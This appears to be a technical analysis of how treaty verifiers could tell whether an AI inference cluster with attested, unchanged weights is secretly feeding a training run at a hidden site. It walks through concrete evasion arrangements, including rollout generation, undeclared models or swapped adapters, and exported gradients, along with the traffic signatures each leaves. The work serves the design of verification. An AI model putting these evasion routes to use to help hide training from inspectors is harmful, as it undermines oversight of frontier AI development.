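# Inference clusters that serve training elsewhere while their own weights stay unchanged

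## What an unchanged-weights attestation proves

Companies train and run AI models on the same kind of hardware, clusters of specialised chips in data centres. If an agreement paused the training of the most capable ("frontier") models but let finished models stay in service, the operator of a cluster would have to show that it only runs them. One form of evidence is an unchanged-weights attestation. This is usually a series of matching hashes, which are short fingerprints of data, and it shows that a model's weights, the numbers that make it up, stayed the same in the cluster's memory over some period. The operator could then argue that the cluster is not training because the weights did not change. That conclusion can be misleading even if the weights stayed the same, because training consists of several kinds of work and only one of them changes a weight.

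### Three jobs that can run in different places

A language model handles text as tokens, which are pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Its output for a given text depends on its weights, a list of numbers that in frontier models runs to hundreds of billions or more. To answer a prompt, the chips pass the tokens through many layers of multiplications by the weights and compute a probability for every possible next token. Software picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process. Each pass through the layers, called a forward pass, reads the weights without changing them. Running a finished model this way is called inference.

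Training starts with the same forward pass. Software then compares the model's probabilities with the token that really came next in the training text and computes the loss, a single number that is high when the prediction was poor. In the backward pass the chips work back through the layers and compute, for each weight, how the loss would change if that weight moved a little. The result is the gradient, a list as long as the list of weights. It occupies memory of its own, so a backward pass by itself changes no weight either. The change comes in the optimizer step, which in its simplest form is

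new weights = old weights − η × gradient

where η is a small step size and the gradient is an average over a batch of examples. A training run repeats this cycle many thousands of times.

In pre-training, the early phase of training, the examples are mostly text from the internet and books. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own examples. It attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and the update makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Each recorded attempt is called a rollout, and producing one takes only forward passes.

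A training run contains three jobs: producing the data, computing gradients from it, and applying the updates. The mathematics doesn't require all three to happen in one building. Engineers usually keep gradients and updates close together because, as Shavit (2023) explains in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, each chip's share of the weights changes after every gradient step so that the next gradient is based on the latest values. The data can be produced further away.

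The optimizer step, which changes the weights, also takes by far the least arithmetic of the jobs in training. By a common rule of thumb, a forward pass takes two operations per weight per token and a backward pass takes four. A batch of a million tokens therefore takes about six million operations per weight, while the optimizer step that follows takes perhaps a dozen or two. A cluster that never runs the optimizer step can still do almost all of the computation, although the step must run somewhere for the rest to be of any use.

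### What follows from matching hashes

A cryptographic hash function turns data of any size into a short string, called a hash. The same data always give the same hash, changing a single digit gives a different one, and nobody has a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. Two parties can therefore compare hashes to check whether the weights in a chip's memory match a registered copy, or last week's weights, while the owner keeps the weights secret.

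Shavit proposed applying this to AI chips, with a prover who operates the hardware and wants to show compliance, and a verifier who checks it. At random moments, special firmware would briefly freeze a chip, copy the region of memory that holds the weights and record a hash of it. If the prover knew the schedule, they could swap in false weights just before each snapshot. Shavit mainly wanted the snapshots as fingerprints of training runs. The weights at any moment are the nearly deterministic product of the data and settings used so far, so an inspector with a hash can demand the records that explain it. He mentions inference in a footnote as a comparatively easy case, in which the verifier could check the weights in memory by a similar method.

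An unchanged-weights attestation is easy to give because honest inference leaves the weights unchanged. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting model weights from theft, describes inference as running on fixed checkpoints (saved sets of weights) that stay in the chips' memory for long periods, with one deployment serving perhaps millions of requests. In training, the parameters change continuously. If the prover were training the declared model (the one it has registered with the verifier) in the ordinary way on these chips, the weight hashes would stop matching after the first optimizer step. A true attestation is useful because it rules out this breach, which is the most obvious one and needs the least planning.

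If the attestation is entirely true, the memory it covers held exactly the declared weights for the whole period, so nobody applied an update to those weights in that memory. It proves nothing else about training. The chips may have computed gradients from those weights and sent the gradients elsewhere. Another developer may have trained a model on text the chips produced. The chips may also have held other weights elsewhere in their memory.

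A hash of the weights records the state of memory and carries no information about what the chips did between hashes. A cluster that stood idle for a month with the model loaded would yield the same series of hashes as one that spent the month serving customers or generating training data for a laboratory elsewhere. The verifier has to hash something else to get evidence of activity. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes one design that hashes the data entering and leaving the cluster. The verifier later picks a stored hash, and the prover repeats the corresponding work. If the new hash matches, the verifier can accept that the cluster carried out that workload the first time.

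A verifier who must judge whether a new frontier model is on its way has to consider the contribution of a cluster that only writes data for others, wherever the last step of training takes place. The operator could fairly say that such a cluster is "not training" in the ordinary sense of the word, but that is little help in making this judgment.

### The declared model and the undeclared model

A cluster whose weights stay unchanged can serve a learner (the hardware that updates the model being trained) in two quite different situations.

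In the declared-model case, the registered model itself generates the learner's training material by solving problems or writing explanations in response to prompts. Everything the prover has said about the cluster is true. The weights stay constant, the outputs come from the declared model, and the requests may be hard to distinguish from those of a large business customer. Only the destination and use of the outputs are irregular.

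In the undeclared-model case, a second model runs on the same hardware, outside what the attestation covers. An NVIDIA H100 AI chip has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so a server with eight of them has 640. A declared model with 200 billion weights at one byte each takes up 200 gigabytes. Most of the remainder would normally hold working data for requests in progress, but a prover that accepted fewer requests at a time could fit another model of the same size there. The chips can also alternate between the two models, keeping the declared one in memory while they run the other, and the hashes match throughout. Shavit saw a related difficulty in his own scheme, because different programs put their weights in different regions of memory and the firmware has to identify which region to log.

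A prover can attest a base model and still run a different model from the declared one by loading an unregistered adapter. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that software applies on top of the base model, and it can change the model's behaviour considerably while leaving every base weight unchanged.

The attestation does not stop the prover from training the undeclared model on the monitored chips, including the optimizer step, because nobody hashes the memory that holds that model. A subtler arrangement puts the learner elsewhere, so the monitored chips never perform an optimizer step on any model and receive new versions of the undeclared model from outside as finished files.

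The two cases call for different checks. If the verifier has a sample of recorded requests rerun on the declared model, the declared-model case passes because that model produced the outputs. An undeclared model's outputs would fail the same test if they appeared in the record, and running that model would use chip time beyond what the declared requests need.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the verifier's task into declared and undeclared uses of computing power. For declared uses, the verifier has to establish that models and outputs were produced as the prover claims, and that the declared models, data and code have the required properties. For undeclared uses, the verifier has to account for the computing time of known data centres and make sure that there are no hidden ones. An unchanged-weights attestation covers part of the verification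 of declared uses. Detecting an undeclared model falls under accounting for known data centres. The declared-model case is harder to deal with, because a cluster can meet every requirement that applies to it and still help train a hidden model, unless the rules also cover what happens to its outputs.

### A pause that lets inference continue

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) contained a "Moratorium Threshold", a limit on the computation in a training run that states would agree not to exceed. A more detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risk of human extinction from advanced AI. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition led by the United States and China, with limits in floating-point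 operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of a chip. States would prohibit any training run above 10^24 FLOP. The limit would be 10^23 FLOP for further training of a model that existed before the agreement, which the draft classes as post-training. Runs above 10^22 FLOP would need approval and monitoring. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) has the same three thresholds. Scher and colleagues put the training of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in 2025, at 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

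Scher and colleagues would keep inference legal. They see legitimate reasons to go on using AI chips for existing services, such as the current versions of ChatGPT, and count this as an incentive for states to join. If inspectors cannot confirm what the chips are doing, the owner must power them off. The international technical body could also restrict the bandwidth between chips "in order to distinguish permitted inference from prohibited training", since, they argue, training with 2025 algorithms needs much more bandwidth than inference. They say less about what the permitted models do. They judged that, as of August 2025, existing models did not obviously seem capable enough for their inference to advance superintelligence by much. In the 2026 conference version, they add that the framework focuses on preventing training and that controlling inference would require more invasive measures.

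The draft defines a training run as "any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters" and lists reinforcement learning as an example, but it does not settle whether a cluster that only produces rollouts is part of one. On a narrow reading, the cluster optimizes nothing and is doing inference. On a wider reading, which seems better, the process is the whole loop of rollouts, gradients and updates, so the cluster takes part in a training run, the rest of which happens elsewhere. Some laws settle the question by counting data generation towards training compute. Even on the wider reading, the verifier still has to discover the cluster's link to the training, and the cluster's unchanged weights are not evidence of that link.

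Papers older than this draft also divide workloads into training and inference. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, argued that cloud companies could probably tell whether a customer's workload was large-scale training or inference from information they mostly hold already, such as billing records and basic technical data. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, concentrated on pre-training, where the distinction is comparatively clear, and noted that international coordination might later have to address inference or post-training. Reinforcement learning is a form of post-training in which much of the work is inference, so a classifier could correctly label a rollout cluster as inference and still miss that it contributes to a training run.

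### Where the learner would sit

All of this assumes a second site where the learner runs. Shavit treats the prover as a "covert adversary", which may gain from breaking the rule but will try only if it can still appear compliant. Such a prover would run the learner on unmonitored compute, meaning AI chips that the verifier does not know of or cannot inspect.

Some of these chips were not tracked in time. Shavit pointed out in 2023 that hundreds of thousands of AI chips were already on the market, many without the necessary security features and some perhaps impossible to locate. He said these chips limit how small a training run his system could reliably detect. His guarantee also covers only the chips that the prover allows the verifier to monitor. Other chips could be in countries outside the agreement, or in buildings that a government is hiding. Estimates of their number vary.

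Some other chips would be unmonitored by design. MIRI's draft requires a group of chips to move into a monitored facility only if its capacity exceeds that of 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues chose this threshold partly because smaller groups are hard to find, and they checked it against their limits on training. At half of peak speed in a low-precision number format, 16 H100s need 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. By the same arithmetic, they would reach the post-training limit of 10^23 in about 73 days. These figures assume that the 16 chips do all the work of the run. If a monitored cluster produced the data, the 16 chips would only have to compute the gradients and updates, and they could reach a given capability sooner than the thresholds suggest.

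The cluster can help such a learner in three ways. It can generate rollouts for reinforcement learning, compute gradients on fixed weights for the learner to apply, or write synthetic data for another model to learn from. The third includes distillation, in which one model trains on the outputs or output probabilities of another. For each, a verifier has to ask what must enter and leave the cluster. Generating rollouts from the newest version of the learner's model requires bringing that version in, perhaps repeatedly, whereas generating worked solutions from the declared model requires little more than a list of problems. Outgoing text is small compared with a gradient that has one number for every weight. The size and frequency of these transfers determine how much the learner gains from the cluster and how much of the exchange a verifier can see without looking inside the chips.

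## Recognising rollout generation for reinforcement learning at another site

Reinforcement learning is the part of training that looks most like inference. A prover who generates rollouts on the monitored cluster still has a problem, because the learner's model changes as it learns while the attested model stays fixed. This matters much more for some methods than others, and for some jobs in the loop it doesn't matter at all.

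### One turn of the loop

Most of the systems below use group relative policy optimization (GRPO) or a close relative. A "policy" in this field is a model considered as something that chooses the next token. One turn of the loop has five steps:

1. The generators receive a prompt, say a maths problem, and write a group of answers to it. This is pure inference.
2. A grader scores each answer. If the grader is a model, this is pure inference too. If it is a program that checks the final number or runs code against tests, ordinary processors can do the work.
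3. Software computes each answer's advantage, which measures how much better it did than the rest of its group. This takes a handful of operations.
4. The learner computes gradients from the answers and their advantages and updates its weights. This is the training step in the ordinary sense.
5. The learner sends its new weights to the generators, which load them in place of the old ones. This is a file transfer.

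Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, give the advantage as follows, apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero:

advantage = (answer's score − group's mean score) / standard deviation of the group's scores

Suppose 4 of 16 answers are correct and score 1, and the others score 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update makes the tokens of the correct answers more likely and those of the wrong answers less likely. If all 16 are correct, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the group adds no learning signal to the update.

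In the ordinary loop, the generators' weights change at step 5, although no training happens on those chips. An attestation covering the generating model would fail at that step. It holds if the prover leaves out step 5 or loads the new weights into memory that the hashes don't cover.

### Generators and learners that already work apart

*INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes a run in which the company Prime Intellect kept the learner on its own cluster while volunteers around the world contributed chips for generation. The run trained QwQ-32B, an open model with 32 billion weights, on 285,000 maths and coding tasks. In each turn, the volunteers' machines wrote 16 answers to each of 256 prompts, and the learner made eight updates from the 4,096 answers.

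Sending the new weights, 62 gigabytes, to all the volunteers took 14 minutes on average. Enough checked answers for a batch came back about 22 minutes after the transfer in a run with shorter answers, and after 29 minutes in a run with longer ones. The learner's part of each turn also took a little over 20 minutes, so its chips were seldom idle. Scores rose only slightly, from 76.6 to 78.8 per cent on a 2024 mathematics competition and from 66.1 to 67.8 on a coding benchmark. Jaghouar and colleagues attribute the small gain to the extensive reinforcement learning QwQ-32B had already had. The run is good evidence that the division of labour works over the internet, but weaker evidence of how much a model can learn that way.

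The generators used 4.5 times as much computation as the learner, or about 82 per cent of the total. Jaghouar and colleagues expect this share to rise, because models succeed less often at harder tasks and need more attempts to produce the same amount of useful data. Fu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *AReaL*, chose a similar split, giving three quarters of their chips to generation after an even division trained more slowly in early experiments.

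By the rule of thumb given earlier, writing a token takes two operations per weight and learning from it takes six, so generation would make up only a quarter of the arithmetic if the learner used every token once. The figures above are higher partly because the INTELLECT-2 generators kept sampling until the learner had a full batch of answers with non-zero advantages, and the other answers went unused. Generation also uses chips inefficiently, because a chip has to read the weights from memory again for each new token and its arithmetic units spend much of that time waiting. A verifier who counts operations can therefore get a much lower share for generation than one who counts chip-hours. The ratio of 4.5 may partly reflect the capacity of the volunteers' machines, since for it to be a count of operations, those machines would have had to generate more than 13 tokens for each one the learner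 used.

AReaL also shows how loosely the two halves can be coupled. Its generators write continuously, and the learner updates whenever it has collected a batch. When new weights arrive, a generator stops in the middle of its answers, loads them, recomputes its working data and carries on, so one answer may contain passages from several versions of the model. A controller limits how old the data can get. It accepts a new request only if

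⌊(N − 1) / B⌋ ≤ i + k

where N is the number of answers requested so far, B the batch size, i the current version number and k the largest lag allowed. With batches of 512, version 10 and a lag of 4, the controller stops at the 7,680th answer. For a model with 32 billion weights, this arrangement cut training from 51.1 to 31.1 hours, with almost the same final score on a coding benchmark (61.0 against 61.2). All the chips were in one cluster with fast links, so the experiment tested separation in time and not over distance.

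Developers have also separated the two jobs for much larger models. The survey *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) lists LlamaRL, which trained models of up to 405 billion weights on 1,024 H100s with generators one version behind the learner. It also lists DORA, with a 560-billion-weight model on 4,096 accelerators.

New weights make up most of the data sent between distant sites. If the answers in one round of INTELLECT-2 averaged 6,000 tokens, they came to about 100 megabytes of plain text, while the weights sent in the other direction came to 62 gigabytes. A cluster whose generator is regularly updated would therefore receive several hundred times as much data as it sent, an imbalance that a verifier could hardly overlook.

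Compression has made this sign much weaker. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, found that about 99 per cent of the weights the generators use stay the same from one update to the next. The learner stores its weights at high precision, but forward passes use a 16-bit format in which a weight has to change by roughly 1/256 of its size before the stored value changes. A weight of 0.05 would have to change by about 0.0002, and a typical update in reinforcement learning is nearer 0.000003. The learner can therefore send only the values that changed, and the generators can rebuild its 16-bit weights exactly. In a live run over the public internet with a 7-billion-weight model, the average transfer was 108 megabytes instead of 14 gigabytes.

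If the same ratio held for INTELLECT-2, its 62-gigabyte transfer would shrink to about half a gigabyte for one update, or perhaps one gigabyte for eight, and would take seconds instead of 14 minutes. Miahi and Belilovsky measured only models of up to 7 billion weights, but they attribute the effect to rounding, which doesn't depend on model size. Commercial developers use similar methods. According to *SparseRL-Sync* (2026), the coding company Cursor trained its Composer 2 model with inference clusters in different places, which rebuilt the latest weights from a chain of changes kept in ordinary cloud storage.

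The volunteers' machines in INTELLECT-2 also hashed the weights they downloaded and compared the result with the learner's hash to make sure they had the new weights. The unchanged-weights attestation uses the same technique.

### When the generator stands still

All these systems update their generators' weights during training, but a prover who uses the declared model as the generator, and has truthfully declared that its weights stay unchanged, cannot. If the learner starts from a copy of the declared model, the first rollouts are on-policy, meaning that they come from a model identical to the learner's own. After one update to the learner, new rollouts are slightly off-policy, and the gap widens with every further update.

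The usual correction is the importance ratio, computed for each token:

ratio = probability under the learner's current model / probability under the model that generated the token

A ratio of 2 means that the current model would choose the token twice as often, so the learner should count it double. GRPO clips large ratios because they make training unstable. For each token, the learner maximises the smaller of ratio × advantage and clipped ratio × advantage, where the clipped ratio is kept between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. INTELLECT-2 used ε = 0.2, which gives a range from 0.8 to 1.2.

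Take a token in a correct answer to which the declared model gave a probability of 0.10, and suppose that each update raises the learner's probability for it by 2 per cent of its value:

| Updates since the generator's version | Learner's probability | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.122 | 1.22 |
| 32 | 0.188 | 1.88 |
| 100 | 0.724 | 7.24 |

At the tenth update the ratio passes 1.2. From then on the clipped quantity is the smaller one, and it no longer grows with the learner's probability, so the token contributes nothing to the gradient. Refreshing the generator would bring the ratio back to 1 and let the learner keep raising the token's probability. With a fixed generator, clipping keeps the learner close to where it began, at least for the tokens it is being trained to make more likely.

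Clipping gives no such protection when the answer was wrong but the learner's probability for the token has risen. The advantage is then negative, so the unclipped quantity is the smaller one and is used, and a ratio of 100 makes the update 100 times too strong. Jaghouar and colleagues traced sudden jumps in their training to this case and capped the ratio at 4. Using a single ratio for the whole answer would be worse, because the token ratios multiply. An average of 1.01 per token over 1,000 tokens gives a ratio of about 21,000.

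Fu and colleagues use a correction that works better with old data. They clip around a recent version of the learner's model and use the generator's probability only to calculate a weight. For example, a token might have a probability of 0.10 under the generator, 0.15 under the recent version and 0.16 under the current one. The current probability is 1.6 times the generator's, so ordinary clipping would exclude the token. It is only 1.07 times the recent version's, so the token still counts, with a weight of 1.5.

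They tested this on a model with 1.5 billion weights, which solved 29.3 per cent of the problems from the same 2024 competition before training. With fresh rollouts it reached 42.0 per cent. When rollouts could be up to eight training steps old, it reached 41.0 per cent with the correction and 35.7 without it. With no age limit, the scores were 36.9 and 34.0, so the corrected run kept about 60 per cent of the gain from fresh rollouts. Each result comes from a single run, and the uncorrected score at a lag of four steps was 23.3, below the starting score, which suggests that chance or a collapse affected the results. Even with no age limit, the generators kept receiving new weights.

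Song and colleagues came closest to testing a fixed generator, using GRPO without any special correction. They held the generator's weights fixed for S = 8, 16 or 32 updates between refreshes, at each of four learning rates η (the step size). For two Llama models with 1 and 3 billion weights, stability depended on the product S × η. Runs with a product of up to 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ remained stable, and runs at 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ or above collapsed, often after appearing to improve. Doubling the number of updates between refreshes therefore meant halving the step size. The collapsing runs failed after 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ / η updates, which is 32 updates at the highest rate and 320 at the lowest.

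Two of their runs show what happened before the first refresh, when all the rollouts came from the starting model. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, the model had collapsed after 32 updates. At half that rate, it survived the 32 updates and collapsed during the next interval. Multiplying updates by learning rate gives a rough measure of how far the learner moved. By this measure, the starting model's rollouts supported training over a distance of between 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ and 3.2 × 10⁻⁵. The long stable runs, which had refreshes throughout, covered up to about 11 × 10⁻⁵ in 1,400 updates, so a generator that never changed might have supported 15 to 30 per cent of such a run. This is an extrapolation from small models trained on one set of maths problems, and Song and colleagues found that the limits differed for another model.

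Other experiments give mixed results. Jaghouar and colleagues saw no loss with rollouts up to four steps old, in a small model with short answers. In one of their set-ups, Miahi and Belilovsky had to refresh the generators at least every eight updates with the Qwen models and every four with a Llama model. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* lists one method that was stable at a lag of 128 and another, μ-GRPO, that worked at a staleness of 1,024 by relaxing the clipping and rejecting the most harmful data. Both results come from models with at most 8 billion weights. The counts are not strictly comparable, because a "step" in AReaL contains several updates and a step in the Llama experiments is one update.

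Filtering out old rollouts is another common remedy. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) measures the lag that builds up while an answer is being generated separately from the lag while it waits for the learner, and discards data based on both. This gave better results than unfiltered training and kept most of the time savings. It would help little with a fixed generator, because all its answers come from the same weights and are equally out of date.

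No correction can supply answers that the generator never writes. If the declared model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, a group of 16 answers has a 1.6 per cent chance of containing a solution, and that chance is the same after a month of training. A generator with updated weights would by then benefit from what the learner had learnt. A declared model can therefore contribute a good deal to the early part of a reinforcement learning run, mainly by making the learner more reliable at what the declared model can already do some of the time. Published results give little reason to think it could sustain a long run alone, although the lag that training can tolerate has grown quickly since 2025.

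### Whole rounds from one fixed model

Some older and simpler methods keep the generator's weights fixed for a while. In rejection sampling, a fixed model writes many answers to each problem, a grader discards the wrong ones, and the learner trains on the rest by ordinary next-token prediction. This training uses no importance ratio or clipping, so the learner needs only the text and can start days or months after the generators have finished.

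The method uses a lot of inference for little training. If the model solves a problem once in 20 attempts on average, 64 attempts have a 96 per cent chance of producing at least one correct answer, and the model generates about 20 answers for each one kept. By the same rule of thumb, generation is then 87 per cent of the arithmetic. This division suits a prover with a large monitored cluster and a small hidden learner.

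Expert iteration repeats the procedure, using the model trained in one round to generate data for the next, so each round can reach problems that were too hard for the one before. The prover can generate the first round's data with the declared model without violating its attestation. To use the improved model for the second round, the prover has to load it onto the monitored cluster and either register it, which discloses that someone trained it, or run it undeclared. The prover can instead keep collecting data from the declared model, but with diminishing returns, because the learner can already solve most of the problems that model can solve.

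Rounds are long, so the cluster rarely needs new weights. A rule based on new weights arriving every half hour, as they did in INTELLECT-2, would miss a prover who loaded them every few weeks.

### Jobs that call for fixed weights

Several models in the loop are supposed to stay the same throughout. A reward model, which developers train beforehand on people's preferences, scores answers. A judge is a general language model that scores answers using written marking instructions. If either changed during the run, the learner would be trained against a changing standard. When a model is learning to hold conversations or serve customers, another model may play the user, and developers normally keep that one fixed too.

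The reference model's weights also stay unchanged, by definition. Many versions of GRPO subtract a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average difference between the log probabilities that two models give to tokens written by one of them. Song and colleagues define the reference as the learner's model before its first update. If that was a copy of the declared model, the declared model is the reference, and the learner needs its weights to stay unchanged. The cluster would process each finished answer in a single forward pass and return one probability per token. However, training can work without these probabilities. Miahi and Belilovsky left the penalty out, in line with recent practice, and INTELLECT-2 gave it a weight of only 0.001.

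Staleness is not an obstacle for any of these jobs, and the attestation would be true throughout the run. But if the monitored cluster only scores rollouts, the hidden chips still have to generate them from up-to-date weights. A judge as large as the learner's model does about as much arithmetic to read an answer as the generator did to write it, so moving the judging to the monitored cluster might roughly halve the hidden site's inference. The reduction could be larger if the judge is much larger than the learner's model or writes long assessments. A teacher model that scores each token of a student's answer gives the learner more information for the same amount of reading, but this is a form of distillation.

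### Changing adapters and refreshed second models

The limits on a fixed generator disappear if the prover can change what the cluster runs without changing what the verifier hashes. One way is to keep the base model fixed and change an adapter on top of it. A common type of adapter adds the product of two thin matrices to each large weight matrix. For an 8,192 by 8,192 matrix, which has 67 million weights, a rank-16 adapter has 2 × 8,192 × 16, or about 262,000 weights, which is 0.4 per cent as many. At that ratio, an adapter for a model of 200 billion weights takes up about 1.6 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, and developers often use lower ranks. The learner trains only the adapter and sends each new version to the cluster. The rollouts are then as fresh as in any published system, and the hashes of the base weights still match as long as the software keeps the adapter separate from them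 in memory.

Companies offer customers custom adapters on a shared base model, so a verifier can't treat every adapter as a sign of cheating. A better rule would require the operator to register adapters along with the base model and would limit how often they change. A customer's adapter may stay the same for weeks, whereas one in a reinforcement learning loop needs replacing every few minutes or hours.

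The other way is to run a complete second model, undeclared, and refresh its weights from the learner. This is the INTELLECT-2 arrangement with the monitored cluster in place of the volunteers, and the declared model plays no part in the training. This method helps the learner most, but it also gives the prover the most to hide, because the cluster receives regular deliveries of weights in addition to showing the usual traces of an undeclared model. If the prover uses only the declared model, the verifier can look only at where the text goes and at the pattern of requests, such as many answers to the same prompt.

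The variants compare as follows, with sizes taken from the examples above.

| What the cluster runs | What has to come in | What has to go out | How long it stays useful to the learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared model writing rollouts | Prompts | Answers as text, about 100 MB for 4,096 long ones | Tens of updates with plain GRPO; longer with corrections, in tests on small models |
| Declared model supplying a round of rejection sampling | A list of problems, once | Answers as text, before or after grading | One round, then diminishing returns |
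| Declared model as judge, reference or simulated user | The learner's rollouts as text, throughout the run | Scores, probabilities or replies | The whole run |
| Declared base model with a changing adapter | Prompts, and a new adapter at each refresh (up to about 1.6 GB for 200 billion weights) | Answers as text | The whole run |
| Undeclared model, refreshed | Prompts, and new weights at each refresh (62 GB for 32 billion weights, or about 1 GB compressed) | Answers as text | The whole run |

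## Recognising gradients computed on fixed weights and applied elsewhere

In every arrangement described so far, the hidden site computes the gradients. A prover could move that job to the monitored cluster as well, so that the learner only has to apply the updates. Computing ordinary gradients requires a backward pass, which answering prompts does not, so this work is not inference even though the chips only read the weights. A smaller family of methods estimates gradients from forward passes alone, and that work is comparable to inference.

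### What the backward pass adds

Most of a language model's weights sit in matrices. In the forward pass, a layer multiplies its matrix W by a vector x and hands the result, y = Wx, to the next layer. These intermediate vectors are the model's activations. The backward pass starts from the loss and works down. When it reaches this layer it already has g, which lists how the loss would change with each number in y, and it does two multiplications (Wᵀ is W with rows and columns swapped):

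slopes to pass to the layer below = Wᵀg

gradient for this layer's weights = gxᵀ

For each weight matrix, the backward pass does two multiplications, one for the gradient with respect to the layer's input x and one for the gradient with respect to the weights. Each takes as much arithmetic as the forward multiplication, so the rule of thumb is four operations per weight per token for the backward pass and two for the forward pass. The weight gradient also requires x, so the chips must keep each layer's activations until the backward pass reaches that layer, or recompute them.

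Neither multiplication in the backward pass changes the weight matrix W, so its hash stays the same throughout. The optimizer step, which would change W and therefore its hash, runs elsewhere.

### A remote machine that applies the updates

Engineers call this division of labour a parameter server. Each worker holds a copy of the weights and computes a gradient on its share of the batch. The workers send their gradients to a server, which averages them, runs the optimizer step and returns the new weights.

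Applying the gradients takes a lot of memory but little arithmetic. A common optimizer stores each weight along with two running averages of its past gradients. At four bytes per number, that comes to about 8 terabytes for a model with 671 billion weights. A handful of large-memory servers with ordinary processors could hold this, so the hidden site might need hardly any AI chips.

The difficulty in applying gradients elsewhere is the amount of data that has to be transferred. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) puts the gradient of DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion weights, at about 1.34 terabytes with 16 bits per number. In ordinary training, each group of chips that holds a copy of the model sends and receives that much at every step, perhaps every ten seconds. The paper estimates that when 72 chips serve the same model to users, the text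 going in and out amounts to about 1.4 megabytes per second, less than a hundred-thousandth of the training rate.

A monitored cluster could add up its gradients internally and send out only the total, but the total is still 1.34 terabytes, and the cluster has to receive new weights. The compression that Miahi and Belilovsky found reduces the data needed to send those weights, because it relies on most stored weights staying the same after rounding. The gradient, however, usually has a non-zero entry for nearly every weight. Engineers can shrink it by dropping small entries or using fewer bits, at some loss of accuracy. Low-communication methods such as DiLoCo reduce traffic by letting each site run many updates between exchanges, so they don't help a site that runs no optimizer steps.

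### Why one fixed point is worth little

If the prover computes gradients only on the declared weights and never receives new ones, all the gradients are for the same weights, and averaging them gives the gradient of a single very large batch. The learner can take one good step with it. After that, the learner's weights differ from the declared ones, and it needs a gradient computed on its new weights.

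A larger batch makes that one step better, but only up to a limit. The average gradient over B examples is the true gradient plus noise, because each example pulls in a slightly different direction. The squared size of the noise shrinks in proportion to 1/B. At some batch size the noise is as large as the true gradient, and a common definition of the critical batch size is exactly this point:

critical batch size = total variance of the gradients of single examples / squared length of the true gradient

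By a standard approximation, the progress of one well-chosen step, as a share of what a noiseless gradient would allow, is B / (B + critical batch size). Suppose the critical batch size is 4 million tokens:

| Tokens in the batch | Progress, as a share of the best possible step |
|---|---|
| 400,000 | 9% |
| 4 million | 50% |
| 40 million | 91% |
| 200 billion | 99.998% |

An ordinary run might take 50,000 steps of 4 million tokens each, or 200 billion tokens in all. A cluster that computed gradients for all 200 billion tokens on one fixed set of weights would do almost the same amount of arithmetic but advance the learner by the equivalent of two ordinary steps. If every step contributed equally, that would be 0.004 per cent of the run. The critical batch size varies with the task and tends to grow as a model improves, but even if it were a hundred times larger, gradients computed on fixed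 weights would contribute very little.

Gradients computed on the declared weights therefore contribute much less to training than rollouts from the declared model, which can support tens of updates or more. To make gradients useful, the prover has to update the weights, and if the attestation is true, that means using an undeclared copy of the model. The same chips could run the optimizer step for that copy, so sending the gradients elsewhere saves almost no arithmetic. Sending them makes sense mainly if the rules forbid optimizer steps on the cluster, or if the learner is combining gradients from several sites.

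### Gradients for an adapter

An adapter makes the arrangement much more practical, as it does for rollouts, because only the adapter has to change. The backward pass still has to propagate gradients through the base matrices, but it can skip the second multiplication, which computes gradients for the base weights themselves. This reduces the whole computation from about six operations per base weight per token to about four.

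The main saving is in the amount of data transferred. At the earlier ratio of 0.4 per cent, a rank-16 adapter for a model with 671 billion weights would have about 2.6 billion weights, and its gradient would take up 5.2 gigabytes.

| Link speed | Full gradient (1,342 GB) | Adapter gradient (5.2 GB) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 megabyte per second | 15.5 days | 87 minutes |
| 1 gigabit per second | 3 hours | 42 seconds |
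| 10 gigabits per second | 18 minutes | 4 seconds |
| 100 gigabits per second | 1.8 minutes | 0.4 seconds |

These times are for one step in one direction. Even on the fastest of these links, outgoing transfers alone would take 12 days for 10,000 steps with full gradients. Training an adapter would need only a connection that many offices have. However, a small adapter can store less than the full set of weights, so it suits fine-tuning better than teaching a model a large body of new material.

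### Frozen lower layers

The prover can also divide the model. Developers who fine-tune a model sometimes freeze its lower layers and train only the upper ones. The monitored cluster could then run training text through the frozen layers and send the activations at the boundary to the learner, which trains the rest. The learner doesn't have to send anything back, because the frozen layers need no gradient. The monitored cluster runs only forward passes, its weights stay constant because the training method freezes them, and the arrangement works for the whole training run.

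How much computation this saves the learner depends on what share of the weights is frozen. The frozen layers take two operations per weight per token, and the trained ones take six. If half the weights are frozen, the cluster does a quarter of the arithmetic. If nine tenths are frozen, it does three quarters, but only a tenth of the model can learn. The learner can also store the activations and reuse them for several passes over the same text.

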